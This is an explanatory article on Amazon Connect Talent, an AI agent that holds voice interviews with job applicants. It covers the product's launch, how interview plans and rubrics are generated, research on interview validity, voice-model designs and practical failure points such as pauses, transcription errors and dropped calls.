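# Amazon Connect Talent: an AI agent that interviews job applicants

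## What Amazon launched and the hiring problem it addresses

Amazon Connect Talent is software that interviews job applicants by voice and scores their answers for a recruiter. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, announced it on 28 April 2026 at an event in San Francisco, along with a supply-chain product called Connect Decisions and a design philosophy called "humorphism". The software turns an employer's existing job description into an interview plan. Once a recruiter approves the plan, the software invites applicants to an interview, which they can take at any hour on a phone or computer. The recruiter then receives scores, full transcripts and notes, without applicants' names or other identifying details. Amazon's announcement leaves the hiring decision to the recruiter. Colleen Aubrey, the AWS senior vice president of applied AI solutions, told Reuters that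 applicants will know AI is screening them.

AWS describes the software as a set of AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task of several steps by itself. Unlike a program that only turns speech into text, an agent can ask a question, choose a follow-up based on the reply, cover the remaining topics and write up the result without anyone prompting it between steps.

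### The steps of high-volume hiring

High-volume hiring means filling dozens to thousands of similar jobs in a short time. Retailers and warehouses do it before the holidays, and other employers do it all year because their staff leave so often. According to TechTarget's *Amazon Connect Talent*, AWS had in mind companies whose jobs sometimes turn over twice a year. At that rate, a company needs 1,000 hires a year to keep 500 posts filled. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs* lists the target industries as contact centres, retail, travel and hospitality, and logistics.

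The hiring process has six steps. The employer advertises the job, people apply, and a recruiter screens the applications to find people who meet the basic requirements. The recruiter or a manager interviews them. The employer then makes offers, often on condition of a background check, and the new employees start work.

Amazon says recruiters often start the week with more applications than they can screen, even when many of the applicants would suit the job. Some of those people never get a reply. The number of applications is also growing because applicants now have AI tools. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reported in November that employers were responding to the extra applications with AI interviews.

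Screening interviews take up far more calendar time than the conversations themselves. TechTarget estimates that interview software can cut the screening of 100 candidates from weeks to days or hours. AWS says an interview with its software typically lasts 10 to 20 minutes. If a recruiter's phone call takes about as long, 100 calls take 17 to 33 hours, less than one working week. Most of the delay must have other causes, presumably scheduling, chasing people who missed a call, and the recruiter's other duties. Software that needs no appointment and can conduct hundreds of interviews at once would remove most of that waiting, regardless of how good its interviews are.

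Employers that hire slowly also lose applicants, because people who want hourly work tend to apply to several employers. Josh Bersin, an independent analyst of HR technology, told TechTarget that applicants like automated interviews because they no longer wait a week to hear from McDonald's or Starbucks before moving on. Both chains already use hiring bots from other vendors. Employers also have to start again when a new employee who does not suit the job leaves early. Amazon's announcement lists all of these problems but gives no figures for them, so readers can't tell which one costs employers the most.

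In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores everyone by the same rules. Each question is meant to measure a competency, which is a job-related ability such as problem-solving. A rubric describes in writing what earns each score on a competency. One of Amazon's launch images shows the AI interviewer asking an applicant about a time they went above and beyond for a customer. Amazon did not publish the rubric for that question, but one might give the lowest score to an answer that describes no specific incident, and the highest to one that explains what the customer needed, what the applicant did and how it turned out. Connect Talent can also give applicants a skills assessment, a scored test separate from the interview.

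Most large employers keep applications in an applicant tracking system (ATS), a database that also records each applicant's progress. During the preview, AWS offered two-way connections to the major systems, so that Connect Talent could add its scores to the records recruiters already use.

Connect Talent covers the middle of the hiring process, from screening applicants to the end of the interview. AWS says in its FAQs that recruiters have to juggle separate tools to post jobs, screen applications, schedule interviews and process background checks. The preview has no features for posting jobs or running background checks, so employers still need other tools for both.

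### From preview to general availability

AWS usually releases a product in two stages. The first is a preview, in which customers ask for access and try the product while AWS is still working on it. The second is general availability, when any customer can buy it.

The preview began on the day of the announcement. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026) lists the features: skills assessments, voice interviews with questions that adapt to the answers, a candidate portal that employers can brand, a recruiter dashboard, set-up tools for administrators and the ATS connections. Customers could request free access, and AWS helped each one set up. AWS promised deployment "in days" on its product page, *Amazon Connect Talent*, but told customers in the FAQs to expect to begin evaluating candidates "within weeks", so it is unclear how long set-up took.

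During the preview, applicants could interview in English, Portuguese, French, Italian, German or Spanish. The service ran in only two AWS regions, the separate areas where Amazon groups its data centres. These were Northern Virginia and Oregon, so a German retailer holding interviews in German would have had to use a service hosted in the United States.

Amazon Connect Talent then became generally available in the week before 21 September 2026. AWS announced this in a weekly roundup. The company's blog page for the product family, AWS's *Amazon Connect*, lists the roundup's headline, and the full text is in Releasebot's *Amazon Web Services Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a site that collects software announcements. The description is close to the one from April, but AWS now also states that the software anonymises all candidate data while the AI evaluates it, and that each score comes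 from a rubric and points to specific evidence in the interview.

The September feature list omits two items from April, the recruiter dashboard and the ATS connections. The dashboard must exist in some form, since the same notice describes recruiters reviewing scores and transcripts. The ATS connections are less certain. AWS has not announced dropping them and may just have shortened the list, but an employer with thousands of applications in an existing database would want to ask before buying.

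The September notice contains no price, list of regions or customer names, and AWS does not appear to have published them elsewhere. The missing price is unusual for the product family. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer Pricing* lists voice contact at $0.038 per minute for the original contact-centre product, and AWS's *Amazon Connect Health Pricing* lists a subscription for clinical note-taking at $99 per user per month. Without a price for Connect Talent, nobody outside AWS and its customers can compare the cost of an AI interview with that of a recruiter's phone call. The lack of named customers matters more for judging the product, because it leaves AWS and Amazon as the only sources on how well it works in practice.

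### What the product does not do

Every feature that AWS describes for Connect Talent concerns people the employer already knows about. The software invites, tests, interviews and scores them. News coverage of the launch invited two misunderstandings, one of which is that the software goes looking for people, as a headhunter does. Bensinger wrote that it will help firms "find, screen and recruit" workers, and AWS's own FAQs open with a similar promise to change how companies "find, assess, and hire" candidates. AWS also promises on the product page to surface qualified candidates whom a recruiter might have missed, but it proposes to do this by interviewing more of the applicants, not by searching for new ones.

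Connect Talent is designed for employers that receive more applications than their recruiters can handle, such as one with 3,000 applications and four recruiters. It would help an employer that advertises 200 jobs and hears from 90 people only if quicker replies kept more of those applicants from going elsewhere.

AWS announced Amazon Connect Talent as a product for other companies. GeekWire described the cloud division as packaging what Amazon has learned to sell it to other businesses, and Pasquale DeMaio, the AWS vice president in charge of the product, gave the same account in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Connect’s second act* (2026). Employers can buy it without the rest of the Connect family. The announcement contains no change to how Amazon itself hires, though Bensinger's report could leave readers thinking that Amazon was about to stop interviewing its own applicants. The report opens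 with Amazon's hundreds of thousands of holiday hires and goes straight on to software that removes the face-to-face interview.

### How Amazon hires its own hourly workers

Amazon's experience is nonetheless central to the sales pitch. The company says it hired 250,000 seasonal employees for the 2025 peak season, and AWS describes Connect Talent as "informed by" technology that Amazon uses to hire hundreds of thousands of associates a year. DeMaio went a little further, telling TechTarget that AWS based the product on Amazon's own AI hiring systems. These statements could suggest that Amazon has used AI to interview warehouse workers for years and is now selling that technology.

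Amazon's recruitment pages do not support that conclusion. In the United States, Amazon's *Warehouse Jobs* promises "no resume or interview required" and lists four steps: an application, a work assessment, a pre-hire orientation and the first day. Amazon's *Frequently Asked Questions* for hourly applicants says that hiring for most hourly roles does not include an interview, and names delivery drivers as the exception. The online application takes about an hour, including time to choose a shift and book an appointment to show identity and work documents. Amazon's grounds for rejecting applicants include work history, answers to the application questions, and the results of a background check and a drug test. The front page of its hourly jobs site advertises same-day job offers.

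According to Amazon's Canadian site, choosing a job and shift takes 5 to 10 minutes, and the application, including a "brief assessment", takes 10. The applicant then sees a contingent offer, which becomes formal only after the background check, the documents and the appointment. The listed steps take 45 to 55 minutes in total and don't include an interview.

Amazon's hiring process varies by country and job. *Get to know our hiring process for warehouse roles*, Amazon's guide for British applicants, describes an online assessment for everyone and a video interview for some roles. It does not specify whether a person or a program conducts the interview. For customer service jobs, which resemble the contact-centre work AWS is targeting with Connect Talent, Amazon's *Customer Service Associate Application Guide* lists a work-style assessment and a virtual job simulation among the possible steps.

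These pages support Amazon's pitch for the skills assessments much better than its pitch for the voice interviewer. Amazon has long experience of testing very large numbers of hourly applicants online and moving them quickly to an offer, and Connect Talent's skills assessments could well draw on it. The 250,000 seasonal hires are poor evidence for the voice interviewer. Amazon does not break the number down by role or country, so the share who had any kind of interview is unknown, but if most of them took ordinary hourly jobs in the United States, most had no interview. Some of them may not even have been seasonal, since an undated holiday appeal on the hourly jobs site, also for 250,000 people, offers full-time and part-time roles as well as seasonal ones.

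In SiliconANGLE, analyst Zeus Kerravala presents the Connect products as versions of systems that already run core parts of Amazon's business, including high-volume hiring. That seems fair for the tests, but Amazon has not supplied evidence that it is true of the interviewer. Neither SiliconANGLE nor TechTarget reports DeMaio saying that Amazon interviews its own applicants by AI voice, though Amazon may do so in some places or have tried it without announcing it.

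Amazon makes same-day offers to warehouse workers by skipping the interview, which is awkward for the sales pitch. An employer that copied this method would give applicants a short test and a choice of shifts, and would not need an AI interviewer. The case for the interviewer depends on jobs in which ten or twenty minutes of conversation reveal something that a test does not. Work with customers is the most likely candidate, since talking to people is a large part of the job.

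## How a job description becomes an interview plan

Connect Talent sets its interview questions and scoring criteria before it contacts any applicant. According to Amazon, AI agents read the job description, identify the competencies the job needs, write questions to measure each one, and draft the scoring criteria for the recruiter to approve. They also prepare the skills assessment.

According to AWS, an employer needs only a job description to get started. An employer can also supply its own hiring principles, which change how the software evaluates candidates. SiliconANGLE adds that recruiters can tune the interview with prompts or "other data", but doesn't specify what data.

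According to AWS's product page, the skills assessment can cover problem-solving, logic, listening, approach to work, and job-specific abilities. AWS showed journalists in Beijing a video of the process in late May. *在数十亿个Agent运行之前，亚马逊先让Agent学会了管库存和招人* (李, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews, says the software generated test questions from the job requirements, and the voice interview followed. AWS has not published sample questions or said how long the assessment takes.

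### What the employer can change

Recruiting managers can edit the competencies and questions before an interview goes live, and the employer has the final say over the assessment's wording. SiliconANGLE reports that recruiters can also adjust the scoring criteria, though AWS's FAQs are less explicit about this. Recruiters can change the score thresholds later, as they learn how scores relate to performance or retention, and build a library of interview templates for different jobs.

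This flexibility matters commercially. Josh Bersin told TechTarget that Google and Facebook had both found recruiting harder to enter than they expected, because HR departments want to customise the software for their own companies. The flexibility also means two employers using Connect Talent for the same kind of job could have quite different interviews, one much better than the other.

### An illustration: a call-centre job

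The plan below is an illustration, not output from Connect Talent. Suppose an online furniture shop writes this job description for its call centre:

"Answer calls about orders, deliveries and returns. Look up the order while the customer is on the line. Apply the returns policy and pass any exceptions to a team leader. Work evening and weekend shifts."

A sensible plan might contain three competencies with one question each. The rubric describes what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5, with 2 and 4 for answers in between.

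| Competency | Question | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing with upset people | Tell me about a time someone was angry with you about something you hadn't caused. | Describes no specific event, or mainly blames the other person | Stayed polite and dealt with the complaint, but never found out what the person wanted | Let the person explain, checked what they wanted, acted on it and describes how it ended |
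| Problem-solving | A customer says her sofa never arrived. Your screen shows that it came yesterday. What do you do? | Insists that the screen is right, or promises a refund at once | Checks one likely cause, such as a wrong address, then passes the call on | Checks the address, asks whether a neighbour took it in, contacts the carrier and tells her when she will hear back |
| Working within rules | A customer wants to return a lamp after 40 days. The limit is 30. He says he was in hospital. What do you do? | Ignores the limit, or refuses and ends the call | Explains the limit and refuses politely | Explains the limit, takes the reason seriously and passes the case to a team leader without promising a result |

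Psychologists call the written descriptions anchors. They help keep one scorer's 3 from being another's 4, so two people who hear "I'd say sorry, but the limit is 30 days" should both give it a 3. The format is common in the industry. *Competencies In Use*, a help page from the rival interview software vendor HireVue, has a separate line for the description of each star rating.

The first question is about past behaviour, and the other two are about an imagined situation. The choice of question type matters for entry-level jobs because an 18-year-old who has never worked can say what they would do about the sofa but may have little to say about angry customers. The wording "someone was angry with you" at least allows an example from school or home.

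The top score of 5 for the lamp question depends on the clause in the job description about passing exceptions to a team leader. If the employer had left it out, an AI agent would have had no information that exceptions were possible, and might well have given a polite refusal the 5.

### Why structure matters

Psychologists judge a selection method mainly by its predictive validity, which is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores predict performance no better than chance, while 1 means they rank applicants in exactly the order of their later performance.

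The most widely discussed recent estimates come from *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which re-analysed decades of research. Structured interviews had an estimated validity of .42, the highest of any method compared. Unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting and forms a general impression, had an estimated validity of .19.

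For example, suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 jobs, half of the applicants would do the job well, everyone who gets an offer accepts it, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve. If the employer chose at random, about 100 of the 200 hires would do well. Hiring the 200 highest scorers from an unstructured interview would raise that to about 121, and using a structured interview would raise it to about 147. Even then, about 53 of the hires would come from the weaker half of the applicants, and the employer would reject many people who would have done well.

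The benefit also depends on how choosy the employer can be. If the same employer had 800 jobs for its 1,000 applicants, structured interviews would raise the share of good hires only to 56%, from 50% with random choice. A warehouse that hires nearly every applicant before Christmas has little to gain from better interview questions.

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gave higher figures, .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones, and employers and vendors relied on them for more than twenty years. Its figures are higher largely because of a correction for range restriction. An employer can measure job performance only among the people it hired, and those people all scored well. In the example with 200 jobs, the correlation would be about .21 among the hires alone, compared with .42 among all 1,000 applicants.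 Researchers therefore adjust the observed figure upwards.

Sackett and colleagues accepted that adjustment where an employer had hired people by their scores. They objected that earlier reviews had also applied it to studies in which employers gave a new test to their existing staff. Those employers had not used the test to choose the staff, so the scores usually varied almost as much as applicants' scores would, and the adjustment made the estimates too high.

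Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disagreed in a reply in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. They argued that existing staff can also be an unusually narrow group, since the employer may have chosen them by something closely related to the test, and that leaving out the correction makes the estimates too low. Sackett and colleagues defended their figures in the same journal. The dispute matters less for interviews than for some other methods, because structured interviews do better than unstructured ones on both sets of figures. The gap is wider on the newer figures, where structure adds about 26 good hires to the batch of 200, compared with about 14 on the old ones.

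The .42 is an average, and Sackett and colleagues estimated that validity would mostly fall between about .18 and .66, depending on the setting. A poor structured interview can therefore be no better than a typical unstructured one. The research covers interviews that people designed and conducted. Connect Talent uses the same basic method, though its follow-up questions vary with the answers. Nobody outside AWS can say where in that range its interviews fall.

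Employers can structure interviews without AI. Louisiana State Civil Service's *SCS Hiring Framework* offers state agencies interview templates that work by phone, by video or in person, plus a dashboard for comparing candidates. Connect Talent's advantage is that it won't start improvising out of boredom after dozens of interviews, as a person using a template might.

### What AWS does not disclose

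AWS calls its skills assessments "science-backed" and says it designed them to predict candidate success. It has not published a validity figure for any of them or said whether "success" means performing well, staying in the job, or something else.

AWS is also unclear about where the test questions come from. Its FAQs mention pre-built templates based on Amazon's hiring science, but they also say that AI agents generate job-specific questions. Amazon could have checked a fixed test against the later performance of thousands of its own warehouse workers. That would be good evidence that the test works for warehouse jobs, but weaker evidence that it works for hotel receptionists. Amazon couldn't have done the same check on a question that an agent has just written. Most likely, the templates set the format and the agents fill in the content. In that case, Amazon's past data supports the format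 but provides little evidence about the particular questions.

Research on conventional tests gives a rough idea of how valid AWS's assessments might be. Sackett and colleagues estimated a validity of .31 for tests of general cognitive ability, which AWS's problem-solving and logic questions probably resemble. Their estimates were .33 for work samples, in which applicants do part of the actual job, and .40 for tests of job knowledge. If AWS has similar figures for its own assessments, publishing them would be an easy way to win over sceptical buyers.

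It is just as unclear how the agent derives competencies. It might choose them from a fixed list, draw on Amazon's records of similar jobs, or infer them from the text of the job description. AWS has not said which, whether an industrial psychologist reviews the output, or whether the same job description produces the same plan twice. An employer could check the last point by submitting one description several times.

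The employer is still responsible for how the product is used. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces the AWS service terms of 28 May 2026, which applied to the preview. These terms required customers to configure the applicant's experience for their own use and made them "solely responsible" for deciding whether the product met their legal obligations, which can include showing that a test relates to the job. An employer that has to defend a question would need to know where it came from, and saying that the AI suggested it and the employer approved it would be a weak justification.

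### How industrial psychologists do it

Industrial psychologists start with a job analysis, a systematic study of what people in the job do. They watch employees at work and interview them and their supervisors. They then list the job's tasks, ask experienced staff to rate how often each task comes up and how much it matters, and work out which abilities the important tasks require. Many also collect critical incidents, which are real occasions when someone handled part of the job especially well or badly. These incidents make good interview questions, and psychologists use what people did in them as anchors for the rubric. They can then try out the questions and, if the employer hires enough people, compare interview scores with later job performance.

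Federal agencies in the United States use a version of this. *Creating Assessments from Competencies*, a guide from the US Digital Service, describes a workshop in which subject-matter experts decide how to assess each competency and then write the assessments. It also recommends that successive rounds measure different things, such as breadth of knowledge and then depth. Connect Talent's product page lists problem-solving among the competencies for its assessments, and an interview plan could easily cover it again. A recruiter reading the draft plan should ask whether the second measurement adds anything.

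HireVue's approach falls between this and Connect Talent's. According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), customers who choose its modular system work with the company's psychologists on a job analysis, which guides the choice of assessments. Each competency has its own set of questions and its own scoring model. Employers can also pick a ready-made set, and HireVue's *AI scored question sets* advises them to match it to the industry, the competencies and the level of experience the job requires. Ready-made questions fit any one job less closely than questions written for it, but because thousands of applicants answer the same ones, the vendor can see which work and drop the rest. That evidence builds up much more slowly when software writes new questions for every employer.

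A job analysis takes up busy people's time, and a shop that needs 300 temporary staff by November is unlikely to commission one. Without Connect Talent, its recruiters would often make up questions on the phone. A generated plan with consistent questions and a written rubric could well improve on that, even if a psychologist would have produced a better plan.

### Where the plan can go wrong

A plan built from a job description repeats the description's faults. Many job descriptions are old, and many are partly advertising. If the furniture shop had asked for "a passionate team player who thrives in a fast-paced environment", an agent would have had almost nothing specific to use and would probably have chosen communication, teamwork and adaptability. Nearly every job requires those, so assessing them does little to identify the right people for this job.

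Inflated requirements can do more harm than vague ones. Suppose a description for a warehouse picker requires "excellent communication skills" because someone copied the line from an office job years ago. A recruiter who knows the warehouse would ignore it, but an agent might make it a competency and write a question for it. Quiet applicants who would pick orders well would then lose points. Because the agent applies the plan consistently, it would repeat the mistake with all 3,000 applicants.

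Some important facts never get into a job description. Experienced staff at the call centre might say that the hard part is typing notes while listening, or that new people leave in the first month because the calls come without a break. Neither fact appears in the shop's four-sentence description, so a plan generated from it would probably miss both.

Vague scoring criteria can also make AI scores unreliable. In October 2026 AWS gave Connect Customer, its contact-centre product, a check that finds questions on staff evaluation forms that AI can't score reliably. Releasebot's *Amazon Connect Updates & Release Notes* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether an employee provided a sales disclosure. A manager would know which disclosure it meant, but the AI needs someone to spell out its contents. An interview rubric that rewards "good customer service" without defining it could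 have the same problem. AWS has not announced a similar check for Connect Talent.

Language models are good at writing questions that fit a job description. *PolyInterview* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for practising job interviews, which had generated 7,665 questions over 1,564 sessions. In 93.7% of sessions, the questions matched their own job description more closely than descriptions of other roles. Ten experts also judged the question plans to be strong. The matching test is fairly easy to pass, since almost any question about stock counts fits a warehouse job better than a nursing job. It also doesn't check whether the job description is correct, so a question about the warehouse picker's "excellent communication skills" would pass whether or not the job requires them. A study would have to follow applicants into work to find out whether those who answer the questions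 well also do the job well.

PolyInterview also tailors its questions to each user's CV. That makes sense for practice, but in real hiring it would make interviews much less structured, because applicants for the same job would get different questions. Connect Talent generates its plan from the job description, so it can ask every applicant the same main questions.

The only safeguard AWS describes against these faults is the recruiter's approval. A recruiter who has never worked in the call centre can spot an odd or discriminatory question, but is unlikely to notice that an important part of the job is missing. The draft plan also looks finished, so it is tempting to approve it with a few changes of wording. An employer could get some of the benefit of a job analysis by asking a team leader and two or three experienced employees to spend an hour going through the draft and saying how the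 best person they ever worked with would have answered its questions.

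## How the AI conducts a spoken interview

After the recruiter approves the plan, each applicant automatically gets an invitation to a web page, designed mainly for phones, where they take the skills assessment and the interview. Amazon suggests taking them during a lunch break, on a weekend, or at 9 p.m. once the children are in bed.

In a sample conversation that 李 reproduces, the applicant says they are ready. The agent introduces itself as their AI interviewer and asks about a time they did more for a customer than expected. AWS's Beijing video showed the agent then asking for details, as a human interviewer would. The call presumably ends when the agent finishes the plan, and the recruiter can play the recording afterwards.

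An interview typically lasts 10 to 20 minutes, though AWS says the length depends on the job and the competencies. That would give each of the furniture shop's three questions roughly three to seven minutes, enough for an answer and a few follow-up questions.

TechTarget lists the chance to re-record an answer as an advantage of AI interview tools in general. AWS did not list this feature for Connect Talent during the preview, and it would not suit a live conversation in which the next question depends on the last answer. An applicant who starts an answer badly would have to say so and try again.

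### Telling applicants that the interviewer is AI

Colleen Aubrey assured Reuters that applicants would know AI was screening them. According to Bensinger, she also acknowledged that AWS was still refining the AI to sound more convincingly human. "There's some art around making that voice interaction natural and human," she said.

The more convincing AWS makes the agent's voice, the more applicants depend on being told that it is an AI, because they could otherwise mistake it for a human recruiter. The greeting in 李's example tells them in its first sentence. AWS did not specify in its preview FAQs whether every interview opens that way, or whether an employer that customises the experience can remove the line.

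Amazon labels all speech from Nova Sonic, its model for spoken conversation, with a nearly imperceptible watermark, according to the company's 2025 technical report. The watermark could help someone trace a recording later, but an applicant on the phone wouldn't notice it.

### Two ways to build a voice agent

The older design is a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser turns the applicant's words into text, a language model writes a reply to that text, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Each program can start before the previous one has finished, so the synthesiser may be speaking the first words of a question while the language model is still writing the rest.

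The newer design is a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio. In Nova Sonic, which uses this design, one component encodes incoming speech for a language model and another turns the language model's output into a voice. The applicant's tone and hesitation can therefore affect the reply. In a chain of separate models, most of that information is lost when the recogniser turns the speech into text.

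AWS did not name the model behind Connect Talent when it launched the preview. In its FAQs, AWS says only that the conversation technology is "similar" to Connect Customer's. AWS added Nova Sonic to Connect Customer in November 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service*, 2025). Chain Store Age's *Amazon releases four new Agentic AI solutions* also links Nova Sonic to Connect Customer and not to Talent.

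Some circumstantial evidence suggests that Talent uses it too. AWS's *Speech-to-Speech (Amazon Nova 2 Sonic)* lists seven languages for the newer version of the model, the six in the Talent preview plus Hindi. The preview also ran in the two regions where AWS first offered Nova Sonic to Connect customers. These matches prove little, though, because the languages are widely spoken and the regions are among AWS's main ones.

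In *Conversation Coach*, Amazon researchers Wu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs using a tool that lets managers rehearse difficult conversations with an AI playing the employee. They built one version with Nova 2 Sonic and another as a chain of Amazon's speech recogniser, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's speech synthesiser. They ran the same 148 conversations through both versions, with a synthetic voice speaking the manager's part.

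| | Nova 2 Sonic | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay before the reply starts | 1.4 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| Delay that 1 reply in 100 exceeds | 2.8 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Estimated cost of a ten-turn session | $0.05 | $0.39 |
| Handling of interruptions | Part of the model | Needs extra software |
| Keeping to a complex role | Occasional lapses | Substantially better |

Four language models graded how well the AI played its role, and all four rated the chain substantially higher for staying in the role and for authenticity. To test whether Claude Sonnet alone explained the gap, Wu and colleagues replaced it with a weaker and cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The chain did about equally well on eight of nine measures, so they attributed the gap to the architecture. That conclusion may go too far, since even Haiku may follow instructions better than the language model inside Nova 2 Sonic.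 Still, the chain has a practical advantage, because its developer can choose the text model that follows instructions best and replace it when a better one comes out.

Wu and colleagues chose the chain for the finished tool, which more than 40,000 managers used over six months. An AI interviewer might call for the opposite choice. Asking a question, probing once or twice and moving on is easier than playing a tearful employee who argues from data, and Nova 2 Sonic coped well with simpler scenarios. Delay also matters more to someone who wants a job. An applicant who hears four seconds of silence after every answer may well conclude that the answer was bad or the line has gone dead.

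Cost should hardly affect the decision. At the rates in the table, ten-turn interviews with 3,000 applicants would cost about $150 with Nova 2 Sonic and $1,170 with the chain. Even if real interviews took three times as many turns and cost several times as much, either option would cost much less than paying recruiters to make 3,000 calls.

The chain is easier to inspect, which could matter to an employer that has to explain a rejection. Its language model receives text, so anyone reading the stored text can see which words led to a follow-up question. With a speech-to-speech model, the transcript is a separate output and may differ from what the model responded to. Wu and colleagues also suggest combining the designs, so that a speech-to-speech model holds the conversation and a text model processes the transcript. That would suit hiring, because scoring can happen after the call.

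### Pauses and interruptions

A voice agent has to work out when the applicant has finished speaking, and it can easily mistake a pause for the end of an answer. This mistake is more likely in interviews, because applicants pause to remember when asked about the past. Replying too soon cuts off an applicant who was about to reach the important part. Waiting longer reduces that risk but slows every exchange.

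Nova Sonic uses the context of the conversation to detect the end of a turn. Developers can also set the pause sensitivity of its successor, Nova 2 Sonic, to low, medium or high, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 Sonic for real-time conversational AI* (2025). A developer building an interviewer would presumably choose low, so that applicants could think for a few seconds without losing their turn. AWS's preview FAQs did not cover how Connect Talent treats pauses or whether employers could change that.

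According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2*, a March 2026 update to the model cut the median delay that users notice by 150 milliseconds. The update also improved turn-taking on ordinary telephone audio, which carries less detail than the sound a web page can record.

Applicants also interrupt, often for good reasons. For example, an applicant might break in during the furniture shop's question about the lamp to ask how many days have passed. Nova Sonic keeps processing incoming sound while it speaks, so it can stop, respond and carry on.

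A chain needs separate software to notice the new speech and stop the playback. In Wu and colleagues' version, the software also deletes the unspoken part of the sentence from the conversation history. Without that step, the language model would continue as if the applicant had heard the whole question. The applicant might then never learn that the customer had been in hospital, and would have little chance of the top score, which requires taking that reason seriously.

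### Follow-up questions and equal treatment

Amazon promises interviews with "consistent, job-related questions" that also adapt to what each applicant says. These aims partly conflict, because applicants who give different answers may get different follow-up questions.

The agent's follow-up questions can change an applicant's score. Suppose two applicants answer the furniture shop's first question by describing a customer who shouted at them about a late order, and both say they stayed calm and apologised. The agent asks one of them what the customer wanted and how it ended, and that applicant's reply supplies what the rubric requires for a 5. The other applicant gets a 3 because the agent accepts the first answer and moves on.

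Banning follow-up questions would remove this problem but could put applicants with less interview practice at a disadvantage. Some people tell a complete story without help, often because they have had more interviews or some coaching. An 18-year-old applying for a first job may have handled the customer just as well but stop after two sentences. A well-designed follow-up question about the missing part can make the interview fairer by giving both applicants a chance to show what they did.

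The best compromise is probably to standardise when the agent follows up and what it can ask about. For this question, the agent could check whether the answer covers what the customer wanted, what the applicant did and how it ended, and ask once about anything missing. Applicants would hear different follow-up questions, but everyone would have the same chance to complete their answer. The agent should also avoid wording that gives the answer away, so "What happened next?" is safer than "Did you ask what the customer wanted?"

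Developers can keep an agent to such a plan by writing the rules into the model's instructions and relying on the model to follow them, or by having ordinary software control the order of the questions and leaving only the wording of follow-ups to the model. AWS offers the second kind of control in Connect Customer, where a business defines a workflow for the conversation to follow when outcomes have to be exact, such as eligibility or compliance (*Amazon Connect Customer announces general availability of agentic CX designer*, 2026). An interview could use the same method, with the approved questions as fixed steps and a limit on follow-ups at each one. AWS did not explain in its preview FAQs how Connect Talent keeps its agent to the plan.

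Relying on written instructions alone would be risky in a long interview. Wu and colleagues found that both of their systems drifted from the assigned personality in conversations of 15 turns or more, though the chain drifted less. An interview with three main questions and several follow-ups to each could easily reach that length. An interviewer that drifted in the same way might probe less, or more leniently, by the last competency.

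Other vendors make a similar promise of consistency. Greenhouse, a hiring software company, explains in *Transforming hiring with Voice AI interviews* that the hiring team sets the questions and criteria beforehand. Every applicant for a role gets the same questions and can also ask about the job and the company. Applicants' questions take up interview time, so an employer would need to decide whether that time counts towards the limit.

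The interviewer's delivery can vary as well as its words, because Nova 2 Sonic adjusts to the rhythm and tone of the person speaking. This is pleasant in customer service, but in an interview it could make the AI sound livelier with a cheerful applicant than with a nervous one. Human interviewers do this all the time, but Amazon has a reason to limit it because it promotes the product as consistent.

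An employer can check much of this from the transcripts. It could pick 30 interviews for the same job and count the follow-up questions each applicant got on each competency. If applicants with high scores consistently got more follow-up questions, and so more chances to add detail, the employer would have reason to doubt the scores.

### Noise, misheard words and lost connections

Applicants who interview at home may have a television on in the background. AWS describes Nova 2 Sonic as robust to background noise and different accents, but gives no figures on the same page. Amazon tested the first Nova Sonic on recordings of real meetings, with echoes and people talking over one another, and reported that it made significantly fewer errors than competing models.

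Speech recognisers are usually judged by their word error rate, the share of words they get wrong. The first Nova Sonic had a rate of 3.7% on English sentences read aloud and 4.3% on English audiobooks. Amazon's separate recogniser had a rate of 5.1% in the coaching experiment, which used synthetic speech. Applicants who hesitate, restart sentences or talk in noisy rooms are likely to be harder to understand. Error rates can also differ by accent, dialect and disability.

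An applicant who talks for eight minutes at 130 words a minute says about 1,000 words, so at a 5% error rate the transcript would contain about 50 mistakes. Most would be harmless, such as "a" for "the". But if "I didn't promise a refund" is transcribed as "I did promise a refund", the transcript says the opposite of what the applicant said. During the call, the applicant may notice an odd follow-up question and correct the error. Afterwards, someone would have to notice that the transcript looks wrong and play the recording.

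The agent can also misspeak. AWS reported that its May 2026 update to Nova 2 Sonic reduced "speech generation hallucinations" by 88% on an internal data set, making spoken codes, amounts and addresses more accurate. It did not publish the rates before and after, so it is unclear how many errors remain. In the lamp question, if the agent said "14 days" instead of "40 days", the customer would fall within the 30-day limit and the correct answer would change.

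Connections can also fail for technical reasons. Nova 2 Sonic limits each connection to 8 minutes, and AWS supplies sample code for renewing the connection and continuing the session. If Connect Talent used the model, a 10-minute interview would need one renewal and a 20-minute interview would need two. Applicants shouldn't notice a successful renewal, but if one fails, the agent could lose track of what they have already said.

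Ordinary problems with phones and browsers are probably more common. OPM, the US government's personnel agency, publishes a help page for online interviews with human interviewers. It covers muted microphones, other programs using the microphone, and applicants who accidentally denied the browser permission to record. A human interviewer can notice the silence and say so, but an AI interviewer needs a rule for telling a silent microphone from an applicant with nothing to say.

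AWS did not explain in its preview FAQs what happens after a dropped call, or whether the applicant can resume at the same question. It also did not mention transferring applicants to a person. A Connect Customer agent can transfer a caller to a live representative at any point, but few recruiters would be available at 9 p.m. An employer could at least give applicants a contact address and a second attempt. Before inviting anyone, it should also hang up halfway through a test interview to see what happens.

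### Reading out AI answers and sending a stand-in

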